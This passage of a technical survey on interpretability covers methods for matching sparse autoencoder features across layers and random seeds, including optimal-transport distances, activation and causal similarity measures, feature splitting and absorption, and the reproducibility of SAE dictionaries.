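The theorem doesn't cover the agglomerative clustering that Cao and colleagues use, because that method has no fixed centres. A tiny change in one distance can change which features are merged. Suppose three features lie on a line at 0, 1.00 and 2.01, and the goal is two groups. The clustering merges the first two features. If the third feature moves to 1.99, the clustering merges the last two instead.

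A guarantee for the actual procedure would need a margin at every merge. If every distance between features is correct to within $e$, then so is the average, smallest or largest distance between two groups. These errors can't change the next merge if the closest pair of groups is closer than the second-closest pair by more than $2e$. Compressing 50 nodes to 5 takes 45 merges, and some of these margins will probably be small. A changed merge doesn't always matter, though, because merging in a different order can lead to the same final groups.

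Cao and colleagues recommend leaving features with small margins ungrouped, but their algorithm has no step for this. A researcher could add one by computing a centre for each finished group and setting aside the features that are almost as close to another group's centre as to their own.

### Other ways to automate the grouping

Three other recent methods group circuit features without transport. No published test compares any of them directly with it.

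Patel and colleagues give a language model short descriptions of the features and ask it to group the relevant ones into supernodes. They present the features in batches of 50, so the method can handle large graphs, and a graph of about 585 features costs around 60 cents. The method found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one. Suppressing these supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

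Arora and colleagues argue that the contexts on which a feature fires don't fully describe its role, because two features can respond to the same input but push the output in opposite directions. They compare which input tokens drive each feature and which output tokens it promotes, then take the harmonic mean of the two similarities. If the input similarity is 0.9 and the output similarity is 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. In their test with 16 clusters, 0.1% of the pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.6% for Ward's method. Transport distances use no information about a feature's effects, so they could group such pairs together.

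Birardi and Paulo ran the model on four or five extra prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, then grouped features by fixed rules based on the tokens where they peak. For the Dallas prompt, this put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. To test the groups causally, they suppressed the supernodes for another state and amplified those for Texas. This changed the answer to Austin for 40 of the 49 other states with their own Texas supernodes, 38 with human-made ones, and none with random features. The method was less successful on questions about who painted famous pictures, where it redirected only 18.9% of answers.

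Cao and colleagues report no causal test of their supernodes. Addition would be a good subject for one, because optimal transport could distinguish addition features from one another in the matching test, while Patel and colleagues found their own labels too coarse for arithmetic circuits.

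## Does a small distance mean that two features are the same?

A small transport distance means that two features fire most strongly in similar contexts, but they can still have opposite effects on the model's output. Whether such features count as the same depends on what a researcher means by "same".

### Four meanings of "same"

Calling two features the same could mean that they have the same decoder vector, fire at the same positions with the same relative strength, change the output in the same way, or fit the same explanation in words. Suvorikova and colleagues define a similarity score for each of the first three. They compare two SAEs trained at the same place in a model, with all decoder vectors scaled to length 1.

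Decoder similarity is the cosine of the two decoder vectors, $d_j \cdot d_k$. Activation similarity measures how much the features fire together. If $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over token positions, it is

$$\rho_{\text{act}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[a_k^2]}}.$$

This is 1 when the activations are proportional at every position and 0 when the features never fire at the same position.

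Causal similarity compares what happens when each feature is removed. Let $F$ be the rest of the model, which turns the hidden state $x$ into logits, the scores for each possible next token. Removing feature $j$ changes the logits by

$$e_j(x) = F\big(x - a_j(x)\, d_j\big) - F(x),$$

and causal similarity is

$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_j \cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|e_j\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|e_k\|^2}}.$$

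It ranges from −1, for exactly opposite effects, to 1.

Decoder similarity and activation similarity don't constrain each other. For example, suppose every hidden state lies along a single direction $g$ and has length $z$. One feature fires only when $z$ is at most 2, another fires only when $z$ is greater than 2, and both have $g$ as their decoder vector. Together they reconstruct every hidden state exactly. Their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0.

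For the reverse case, suppose every hidden state is $z(g_1 + g_2)$, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ at right angles. One feature writes $z g_1$ and the other writes $z g_2$. They always fire together with equal strength, so their activation similarity is 1 and their decoder similarity is 0. Training an SAE for sparsity would favor merging this pair, since one feature could replace both. Real features will probably show milder disagreement between the two measures.

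### Co-activation limits causal similarity

Suvorikova and colleagues also show how the three scores are related when $F$ is approximately linear. Let the matrix $J$ describe how a small change in the hidden state changes the logits, and suppose that $J$ is the same for every input. Removing feature $j$ then changes the logits by $-a_j J d_j$. Only the activations vary between positions, so the average product of two effects is

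$$\mathbb{E}[a_j a_k]\;(J d_j \cdot J d_k).$$

Dividing by the sizes of the effects gives

$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \rho_{\text{act}}(j,k)\cdot \cos(J d_j, J d_k).$$

A cosine is never greater than 1, so causal similarity can't exceed activation similarity. If two features have an activation similarity of 0.6 and a cosine of 0.9 after multiplication by $J$, their causal similarity is 0.54.

The cosine in this formula can be very different from the decoder similarity. For example, two decoder vectors proportional to $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$, where $u$ and $v$ have length 1 and are at right angles, have a decoder similarity of 0.98. But if $u$ has no effect on the output, only the $v$ parts matter, and they point in opposite directions, so the cosine of the effects is −1. Even if $u$ does have some effect, the cosine is −0.8 when the rest of the model amplifies $v$ 30 times as much as $u$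 and keeps the two at right angles.

In a real model $J$ depends on the input, so the simple bound can fail. If two features each fire with strength 1 at two positions and share one of them, their activation similarity is 0.5. But if the logits are three times as sensitive to both features at the shared position as elsewhere, that position accounts for most of the average effect, and causal similarity can reach 0.9. For this case, Suvorikova and colleagues replace the bound with a sensitivity-weighted version of co-activation.

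Removing a feature has no effect at positions where it isn't active, so two features that never fire together have a causal similarity of 0 for any $F$.

### Where the transport distance differs

Unlike activation similarity, the transport distance accepts nearby contexts in place of shared ones. The two measures can disagree in both directions, as these cases within a single layer show:

| Two features that | Transport distance | Activation similarity | Causal similarity |
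|---|---|---|---|
| fire identically and write the same vector | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| fire identically and have opposite effects | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| agree on their top 500 positions and nowhere else | 0 | 0.04 | at most 0.04 if $J$ is constant |
| fire on "Monday" and on "Tuesday" | probably small | 0 | 0 |

The third row assumes that each feature fires at 12,800 positions with almost equal strength, so that they share only 500/12,800 of them.

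The last row shows that the causal score also has a limit. Features for Monday and Tuesday may well promote the same next words, such as "morning", but the score is 0 because it compares effects on identical inputs. The transport distance is more useful for grouping weekday features, but it could mislead a researcher who wants to swap one feature for the other.

The distance could include the features' effects. Each point could consist of the context's hidden state followed by the change in the logits when the feature is removed there. Features with the same contexts and opposite effects would then be far apart. This takes one extra run of the model per context, or 13,000 runs for a target and 25 candidates with 500 contexts each, and requires choosing how heavily to weight the effects against the contexts. Cao and colleagues' general framework allows other reference spaces, but they don't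 test one like this.

### The same explanation in words

Explanations are a coarse way to decide whether two features are the same. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines five features from one SAE whose descriptions all refer to coffee. When the model was given phrases chosen to fit each description, all five features fired on every category of phrase and their activations didn't distinguish them, although each had been expected to fire most on its own phrases. Either the features don't differ in the ways described, or the phrases were too crude to reveal the differences.

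A plausible explanation isn't evidence of a reproducible feature either. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and automatic explanations of their features could still score well. But few of those features reappeared when the SAEs were retrained from another random starting point.

### Reading a feature's output from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026) observe in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that a feature reads through its encoder weights and writes through its decoder vector. They compare the encoder weights with the model's token embeddings to find which input tokens tend to switch the feature on. To find which output tokens it promotes, they normalise the decoder vector and multiply it by the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn its last hidden state into logits. Neither calculation requires any text.

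A feature counts as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and in embedding, and if its scores are concentrated on few tokens. By the output-side test, about 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B qualify. Removing 100 such features per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B confirmed that the scores predict effects on the model's output. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, removing a semantic feature changed the logit of its top token more than removing a non-semantic feature of matched size at the same position. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the matched features.

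These token scores could separate two features that look identical under the transport distance, and they could be compared between layers because every feature gets one score per vocabulary token. But the calculation skips all the layers between the feature and the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no early features pass the output-side test, while more than half do at the last layer. The pattern is reversed on the input side. An early feature and a late one could therefore belong to the same chain of computation but have completely different output scores.

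Many features may not promote particular tokens. Liu and Deng also multiply decoder vectors by the query and key matrices of the next attention layer. This shows whether a feature changes which positions a given position attends to, or how much attention that position receives from later ones. A feature could have a precise role in attention that neither its top contexts nor its top output tokens reveal.

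### What a causal test would add

The substitution test by Cao and colleagues measures only the overall prediction loss, which barely distinguished good matches from bad ones. A more direct test would remove the target feature and its match in separate runs and compare how the logits change at each position. Removing one feature could raise the loss as much as removing the other but make different words less likely, and comparing the logits would reveal that difference.

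*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) applies an output test to matched features in DINOv2, an image model. It recommends reporting both how many matched pairs pass this test and how many have a high decoder cosine. The share of pairs that pass rises from layer 6 to layer 11. The study compares SAEs for the same layer, so it doesn't show how often matches between layers would pass.

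The test has to compare effects in the same contexts, because one feature's effect can vary a lot between contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual features of Gemma-2-2B in many contexts. They used the SAE's reconstruction with and without the feature, so that reconstruction error didn't distort the comparison. Few features pushed the logits in one consistent direction. Features involved in recalling which country a city is in had more structured effects, though these usually spanned several directions. Features involved in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt had mostly diffuse effects.

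A copying feature should promote whatever word the prompt requires, so its effect should vary with the context. Suppose it promotes a different word in each of 100 contexts, with equal strength. Its average effect has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with its effect in any one context. Two perfect copies of this feature would have a causal similarity of 1 if compared context by context, but they could look unrelated if each copy's effects were averaged over a separate set of contexts.

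The results of removal tests also depend on the SAE used. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) removed features that each respond to one particular token, testing six language models and three families of SAEs. A feature for the same token could be necessary in one family and redundant in another. Two features can therefore represent the same thing but have different effects when removed, if their SAEs distribute the same function differently across features.

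### Does a unique counterpart exist?

All of these comparisons assume that the other dictionary contains a matching feature. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this in the easiest setting, where the SAEs had the same model, layer and training data and differed only in the random seed that sets their initial weights. They paired features one-to-one by encoder weights and again by decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings agreed and both cosines were at least 0.7. On this measure, 30% of features were shared for SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, and 42% for SAEs with 32,000 features on Pythia-160M.

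Training SAEs with more seeds only slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these features had good explanations, so they weren't simply noise. Overlap between SAEs was lower with larger dictionaries and higher with longer training.

If changing the seed alone can replace more than half of a dictionary, a feature in one layer may lack a counterpart in another because the second layer's SAE did not learn it, even though the model still represents the concept there. Some of the features that Balcells and colleagues saw vanish between layers of GPT-2 may have vanished only from the dictionary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that matches with the next layer in GPT-2 occur mainly among features that also reappear across seeds, which fits this explanation.

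SAE Match and the Gemma experiments by Cao and colleagues both used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection. Its developers at Google DeepMind say that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, and Paulo and Belrose think the success of SAE Match probably depends on this. The shared seed didn't make features line up by index, since Balagansky and colleagues found high errors when they paired features that way. But it could still make neighbouring dictionaries more alike than independently trained ones, which could help any matching method.

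#### Are there canonical features?

A set of canonical features would be a unique and complete list of the model's basic units. Leask and colleagues argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that SAEs don't provide one. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and found that some improved the smaller SAE's performance, so its dictionary was incomplete. They also trained an SAE on the decoder vectors of another SAE. Many of these vectors were combinations of features found in smaller SAEs, so the features of the larger SAE weren't basic units.

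In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the opposite view. They assume that a model builds each representation from a few "atoms" in a large fixed set. Under further conditions on the data and training, they prove that an SAE recovers the most common atoms first. An atom is guaranteed to appear if it is common enough compared with all the atoms that don't fit into the dictionary. Small and large SAEs should then share their common features and differ in the rare ones.

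The test used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the features for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in all five larger SAEs, the largest with 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. For principal components, which depend much more on the data, the share was never above 15%.

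These results are hard to explain if features are arbitrary, but they don't establish that every feature is an atom. Around 30% of the features in the small SAEs failed the test, and the largest SAE couldn't be tested because there was no larger one to compare it with. The results for whole texts may also not apply to hidden states of single tokens. The theory does suggest that common features are more likely to have counterparts. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* gives some support for this in GPT-2, where features that almost never reappeared fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that almost always did. The pattern was less clear in Pythia, where many unmatched features fired more often than the shared ones.

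#### Different features, same space

SAEs trained with different seeds may sometimes differ only in how they divide up the same space. Suppose one SAE has three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has features along (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the whole space, but no cosine between features from different sets is greater than 0.67, so none of the features would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7.

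*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* studied 96 SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. The unstable features of one SAE rarely reappeared individually in others, but the main directions they spanned also described the other SAEs' unstable features well. Removing unstable features affected reconstruction and prediction much less than removing stable ones, even after a correction for how often they fire. For an unstable target, it may make more sense to look for a matching group of features than for a single counterpart.

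### Making dictionaries reproducible

The choice of SAE has a large influence on stability. In the GPT-2 experiment, a feature counted as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and as unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%:

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on activations | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
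| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

The most stable SAE in the table is also the worst at reconstructing hidden states. TopK, which Cao and colleagues chose for GPT-2, is the least stable. Longer training improves stability up to a point, but about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Pooling several runs can avoid the trade-off. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* collected features from SAEs with different seeds, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE. This method requires training several SAEs for each layer. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead tries to improve stability within a single run by constraining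 the weights.

Any matching method needs a check against chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained with little compute, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the decoder similarity between seeds is still within 1.5% of what random dictionaries would give. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't show that an SAE is ready for matching.

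### Useful without being unique

A match can be useful without being unique. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the hidden states, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task. Similarly, a resident can divide a town by postal district or by school district without believing that either is the only correct division.

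The standard for a good match then depends on its purpose. For labeling the features of a circuit or following a topic through the layers, two features that fire in similar contexts are often a good enough match. To steer the model, a researcher needs features with similar effects and should test the match by intervening on the features. The claim that the model itself carries one feature from layer to layer would be stronger if the researcher retrained the SAEs with several seeds and found a match with the same contexts and effects each time.

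## Should features be matched one at a time or all together?

Matching features one at a time is enough to find the closest counterpart of a given feature. It works less well for showing that a feature has split in two, or for measuring how much two dictionaries differ. A single transport plan between all the features of both dictionaries can do both, but the result depends heavily on how much mass each feature receives. The main tests of such plans compare SAEs at the same layer.

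### What the plan moves

Cao and colleagues match features one at a time. Each transport plan moves mass between the contexts of two features, and they match each target feature to its nearest source feature, regardless of how the other targets are matched.

In a dictionary plan, the mass is distributed over features, and a single plan matches them all together. If the plan sends more mass from one target to a source, that source can receive less from the other targets. At a higher level, the mass can be distributed over the layers of two networks.

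### A feature that splits

Suppose dictionary A has features for cities, dates and brackets. Dictionary B has identical features for dates and brackets, but two features for cities. One fires on European cities and the other on all other cities, with the same activations as A's city feature.

Let a feature's energy be its average squared activation. In A, the cities feature has 50% of the energy, dates 30% and brackets 20%. European cities account for 64% of the cities feature's energy, so the shares in B are 32% for European cities, 18% for other cities, 30% for dates and 20% for brackets.

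The ground cost is $2(1 - \rho_{\text{act}})$, where $\rho_{\text{act}}$ is the activation similarity. This cost is 0 for features that fire in proportion and 2 for features that never fire together. The cities feature has a similarity of $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$ with European cities and $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$ with other cities, so the costs are 0.4 and 0.8. For the dates and brackets features, the cost is 0 for a match with their copies and 2 for a match with anything else.

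| Method | Match for "cities" in A | Match for "other cities" in B |
|---|---|---|
| nearest neighbour, from A to B | European cities | none |
| nearest neighbour, from B to A | European cities and other cities | cities |
| one-to-one assignment | European cities | none |
| soft plan, equal mass per feature | 75% European cities, 25% other cities | a third each from cities, dates and brackets |
| soft plan, weighted by energy | 64% European cities, 36% other cities | cities |

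A nearest-neighbour search reveals the split only when it runs from B to A. A one-to-one assignment, as in SAE Match, misses it in both directions. It can also create a false match. If A had a fourth feature with no counterpart, the assignment would have to pair it with "other cities". *Convergent Learning* (2015) describes this problem for the units of image networks. Nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching agreed on most units, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. In one case, the one-to-one assignment matched five of six similar filters well but left the sixth with an almost unrelated partner.

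The equal-mass plan recovers the split but also adds two false links. Each feature holds 1/3 of the mass in A and 1/4 in B, so dates and brackets each have 1/12 more than their copies can receive. The surplus goes to "other cities" at the maximum cost. These false links account for two thirds of the plan's total transport cost of 0.50. The energy-weighted plan has a total cost of 0.272, all of it from the split.

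### Soft matching: equal mass for every unit

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, introduced the equal-mass plan to compare the individual units of neural networks, or of networks and brains. Each unit is a point whose coordinates are its responses to a shared set of stimuli. If the networks have $N_x$ and $N_y$ units, each unit has mass $1/N_x$ or $1/N_y$. The ground cost is the squared Euclidean distance, and the soft matching distance is the square root of the lowest total cost:

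$$d(X,Y) = \sqrt{\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\, \|x_i - y_j\|^2}.$$

The soft matching distance is a 2-Wasserstein distance, so it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. When the two networks have the same number of units, at least one optimal plan is a one-to-one assignment, and usually no other plan is optimal. Soft matching therefore can't show one feature splitting into several when the two dictionaries are the same size, unless several plans tie for optimal.

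Soft matching's advantage over nearest neighbours is clearest when the networks differ in size. Khosla and Williams give an example with two uncorrelated networks of three units, X and Y, and a third network, Z, with six. Every unit in X and Y has a perfect match in Z. The average nearest-neighbour similarity is 1 between X and Z and between Y and Z, but 0 between X and Y. Soft matching gives Z a similarity of 0.5 with both X and Y. Nearest-neighbour matching could also make a very large SAE dictionary look similar to every smaller one.

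The network simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, can compute the equal-mass plan exactly, as *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) describes.

#### Soft matching with SAE features

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) applied soft matching to SAE features in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. They argue that superposition makes networks look less alike than they are. If one network gives each feature its own neuron and another mixes $n$ features equally in each neuron, the best correlation between neurons is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.58 for three features. If two SAEs separated the features perfectly, the best correlation between SAE features would be 1.

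Longon and colleagues first tested this on toy networks that had to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Replacing the neurons with SAE features raised the soft matching score for networks with 16 or 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8. The researchers suspect that the two 8-neuron networks had learned too few features in common.

Longon and colleagues then compared image networks trained from different random seeds, always at corresponding layers. SAE features raised the score at both tested layers of a vision transformer. In ResNet50, a convolutional network, they raised it at the deep layer but lowered it at the intermediate one. The gains fit the argument about superposition, but the researchers can't rule out that the SAEs built new representations instead of recovering existing ones.

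### Weighting features by energy

Suvorikova and colleagues give each feature a mass proportional to its energy. They scale every decoder vector to length 1, so the energy $w_j = \mathbb{E}[a_j^2]$ is the average squared length of what feature $j$ adds to the reconstruction. Dividing by the dictionary's total gives the weights:

$$p_j = \frac{w_j}{\sum_{\ell} w_\ell}.$$

The weights $q_k$ of the other dictionary are defined in the same way. With the ground cost $c_{jk} = 2(1 - \rho_{\text{act}}(j,k))$, the plan minimises

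$$\sum_{j,k} c_{jk}\,\pi_{jk} + \varepsilon \sum_{j,k} \pi_{jk} \log \frac{\pi_{jk}}{p_j q_k},$$

where the rows of $\pi$ must sum to $p$ and the columns to $q$. The second term measures how far the plan is from the fully blurred plan $p_j q_k$. Because the row and column sums are fixed, it differs from the negative entropy only by a constant, so the Sinkhorn algorithm solves this problem too.

The dictionary cost is the transport part alone, $D = \sum_{j,k} c_{jk}\,\pi_{jk}$. The transported fraction $T_{jk} = \pi_{jk}/p_j$ is the share of feature $j$'s mass that goes to feature $k$. Substituting it gives

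$$D = \sum_j p_j \sum_k T_{jk}\, c_{jk},$$

so the cost is a sum of contributions from individual features. In the example, "cities" contributes $0.5\,(0.64 \cdot 0.4 + 0.36 \cdot 0.8) = 0.272$ and the other two features contribute nothing. A researcher can therefore see which features make two dictionaries differ. The cost counts a split as a difference, even though B's features reconstruct the same vectors as A's.

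The weights can also limit a fraction. If $q_k$ is half of $p_j$, at most half of feature $j$'s mass can go to feature $k$, however similar the two features are. Dividing $\pi_{jk}$ by $q_k$ instead gives the share of feature $k$'s mass that comes from feature $j$, which can be very different.

### Splitting and absorption

Suvorikova and colleagues analyse splitting with a parent feature and its children in isolation. Only one transport plan is possible in that case, because all the parent's mass must go to the children and each child must receive exactly its weight. The fractions therefore equal the children's shares of the parent's energy, 64% and 36% in the example, for any amount of blurring.

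In absorption, by contrast, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose dictionary A has a feature for cities and another for Paris, and both fire with equal strength on "Paris". In dictionary B, the cities feature fires on every city except Paris, and a merged Paris feature contributes what both features did in A.

Some training objectives favour merging features. If the two original features each have an activation of 1 on "Paris" and their decoder vectors are at right angles, the merged feature needs an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, compared with a total of 2 for the originals. A penalty on the sum of activations is therefore lower for B, while the reconstruction is the same.

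Let the cities feature have an energy of 100, of which 36 comes from Paris. The Paris feature in A then has an energy of 36. In B, the remaining cities feature has 64 and the merged feature has $2 \cdot 36 = 72$. The optimal plan without blurring, before dividing by the total of 136, is:

| | to cities except Paris (receives 64) | to merged Paris feature (receives 72) |
|---|---|---|
| from cities (holds 100) | 64, at cost 0.4 per unit | 36, at cost 0.8 per unit |
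| from Paris (holds 36) | 0, at cost 2 per unit | 36, at cost 0 per unit |

The plan sends 36% of the cities feature's mass to the merged feature, which is the share that the merged feature absorbed. In the plan's column for the merged feature, half of the mass comes from each original feature. The dictionary cost is $(64 \cdot 0.4 + 36 \cdot 0.8)/136 = 0.4$.

This reading depends on the ground cost. Suvorikova and colleagues construct a case in which the general and merged features push the output up and the specific feature pushes it down. If the cost is based on causal similarity, it is high between the specific and merged features because their effects are opposite. The optimal plan then sends the specific feature's mass to the remaining general feature instead, and the fractions no longer show what was absorbed.

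### Tests on SAEs with different seeds

Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs that differ only in their random seed. The smallest model they used, TinyStories-1M, generates simple children's stories. They trained five SAEs with 64 features each on one layer's output and compared them on 768 story openings about animals and 768 about family.

The same SAEs agree slightly less on family stories than on animal stories. With $\varepsilon = 0.30$, the average cost over the ten pairs of SAEs was 1.028 on animals and 1.054 on family, a difference of 0.02639 (95% interval 0.02277 to 0.03002). This interval accounts for the choice of documents but treats the SAEs as fixed. In a second run with 20 SAEs, an interval that also accounted for the choice of seeds was 0.02173 to 0.03050.

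About 64% of the difference came from changes in the features' weights and 36% from changes in which features fire together. When the features were weighted equally, the difference shrank to 0.0014 and its interval included zero. Comparing decoder vectors alone could not have shown any difference, because the vectors don't depend on the text.

The effect didn't carry over when the test was repeated on three larger models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M. With ten seeds and 3,072 features per SAE, the interval included zero in all three.

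#### One feature inside another

Two features from different TinyStories-1M SAEs both had "mom", "dad" and "my" among their top tokens. On family stories, at $\varepsilon = 0.10$, the transport plan sent 98.75% of the first feature's mass to the second. This made up only 54.76% of the second feature's mass, since the second had about 1.8 times the weight. A nearest-neighbour search would pair the two features without showing that nearly half of the second is matched with other features.

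#### Where the cost comes from

In the larger models, the least energetic features together had about 10% of the energy but accounted for 28–40% of the dictionary cost. The most energetic features had about half the energy and accounted for 16–29% of the cost. The ranges cover six combinations of model and dictionary size, without confidence intervals.

The high-energy group had only 2 to 16 features, out of 3,072 or 6,144, and many of them fired on punctuation and function words. Energy weighting makes sense for judging how well two dictionaries agree on most of the reconstruction. A researcher looking for rare, specific concepts will probably learn more from the individual contributions than from the total.

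Blurring also limits what we can conclude from the fractions. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared each SAE with itself at $\varepsilon = 0.10$, the plan left 77–81% of the mass on the identical feature in GPT-2 but only 28–29% in Pythia. A low fraction in Pythia is therefore weak evidence that two features differ. The "mom" and "dad" result is more reliable, because the plan left 99.8% of the mass on the identical feature in TinyStories-1M.

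### Extending the plan across layers

These experiments all compare SAEs at a single location in the model. The activation cost could also work between layers without changes, since both layers process the same tokens. But it assigns the maximum cost of 2 to every pair of features that never fire together, even if they fire in similar contexts.

Features could instead be matched by the distance between their distributions over contexts. A transport plan for each pair of features would give the distance between them, and a final plan would use those distances to match the two dictionaries. Computing all the pairwise distances could take days for large dictionaries, but distances between centroids could be used instead and would be much faster to compute.

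Missing features are a harder problem because they can change how other features appear to split. Suppose dictionary B in the splitting example has no feature for brackets. Its remaining weights become 40% for European cities, 22.5% for other cities and 37.5% for dates. The plan must still assign the 20% of mass on brackets in A, and it sends that mass to "other cities" and "dates". As a result, the optimal plan sends 80% of "cities" to European cities and 20% to other cities, instead of 64% and 36%.

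Features may often lack a counterpart in another layer, given how many Balcells and colleagues saw appear and disappear in GPT-2. Unbalanced transport is the natural way to handle this because it can leave mass unmatched in exchange for a penalty. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that small errors in the ground cost change an unbalanced plan only a little, but they don't test one on SAEs. A researcher would also have to choose the penalty, which determines when a feature counts as missing.

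Dictionary plans can be chained across several layers. If one plan sends 64% of "cities" to European cities, and the next sends half of that feature to French cities, the chain sends 32% of "cities" to French cities. Unlike a chain of single matches, a chain of plans can follow every branch of a split. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the chain agrees with the direct plan when features only split into ever narrower ones and there is no blurring. Real features also merge and vanish, and the proof doesn't cover those cases.

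### Matching units and layers together

So far the researcher has chosen which two layers to compare. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, also let transport choose the layers. Their method has two levels:

1. For every pair of layers from two networks, an equal-mass plan matches the units. Its total cost measures how different the layers are.
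2. A second plan uses these costs to match the layers. All layers within a network have equal mass.

If one network has 12 layers and the other has 24, each layer of the first holds 1/12 of the mass and each layer of the second can receive only 1/24, so every layer of the shallower network must spread its mass over at least two layers of the deeper one. With equal depths, an optimal plan pairs the layers one-to-one.

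Shah and Khosla tested the method by reconstructing one network's activations from the other's on held-out prompts. For Llama-3.2 1B and 3B, the reconstruction had a correlation of 0.558 with the true activations, compared with 0.505 when each layer used only its best partner. The multi-level plan did better in all six pairs of language models, by 0.007 to 0.053. It also matched early layers with early ones and late layers with late ones, although the method does not require this order.

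Part of the gain probably comes from combining any several layers. In four of the six pairs, a version with randomly shuffled layer matches also beat the best single partner. Choosing the right layers raised the score by between 0.009 and 0.048 over the shuffled version.

On brain scans of four people viewing the same images, the method reconstructed activity about as well as separate matching did. Unlike separate matching, it also correctly matched each visual region with the same region in another person. Shah and Khosla also added a third level to match 154 training checkpoints of two small Pythia models, and the resulting transport plan roughly followed the order of training.

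Results for vision models were mixed until Shah and Khosla allowed the method to rotate each layer's activations before matching. The rotated version had the highest score in all ten pairs. But rotation mixes units, so it would destroy the identity of SAE features. The unrotated method could in principle match SAE features, but every feature in a layer would have the same split over target layers, even if one passes through unchanged and another soon disappears. Solving the unit-level problems exactly also takes a lot of compute for wide layers.

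### Do tokens move along an optimal plan?

A model itself also moves mass between layers by turning each token's hidden state at one layer into its hidden state at the next. In *Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth*, Quemy (2026) asked whether this movement is the optimal transport from one layer's cloud of hidden states to the next layer's. If it were, a researcher could use the two clouds alone to work out which states belong to the same token.

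Quemy studied Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m. The main test represented each token type as one point per layer, the average of its hidden states over a corpus. Quemy reduced the states to 16 dimensions, removed the shift common to all tokens, and computed an exact optimal assignment between 4,000 points from one layer and a separate sample of 4,000 from the next. The table gives the rank correlation between the actual moves and the optimal ones in Pythia-160m.

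| Step in Pythia-160m | Agreement with the optimal moves |
|---|---|
| first | 0.41 |
| middle steps | 0.38–0.62 |
| second to last | 0.80 |
| last | 0.89 |

Pythia-410m reached 0.88 at its last step. In a separate comparison of Pythia-160m's training checkpoints, training raised agreement at the last step from 0.64 to 0.86 but lowered it at the first step from 0.52 to 0.37. A linear stretch of the cloud explained most of the movement at the last step in Pythia-410m, but only 39% in Pythia-160m.

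The total transport cost was close to the minimum at most steps where Quemy could measure it, but these were only four of twelve steps in the smaller model and five of twenty-four in the larger. In the middle layers, tokens moved less than the typical gap between sampled points, so the modest agreement there may come from the sampling rather than the model.

These results support matching features by looking up contexts by token position, as Cao and colleagues do. Their method takes the pairing from the model's computation, so it is correct whether or not the movement is optimal. A method that inferred the pairing from the two clouds would be less reliable, especially at the first layer. Even at the last step, agreement fell from 0.89 to 0.74 when Quemy replaced token averages with individual occurrences, which are what a feature distribution contains.
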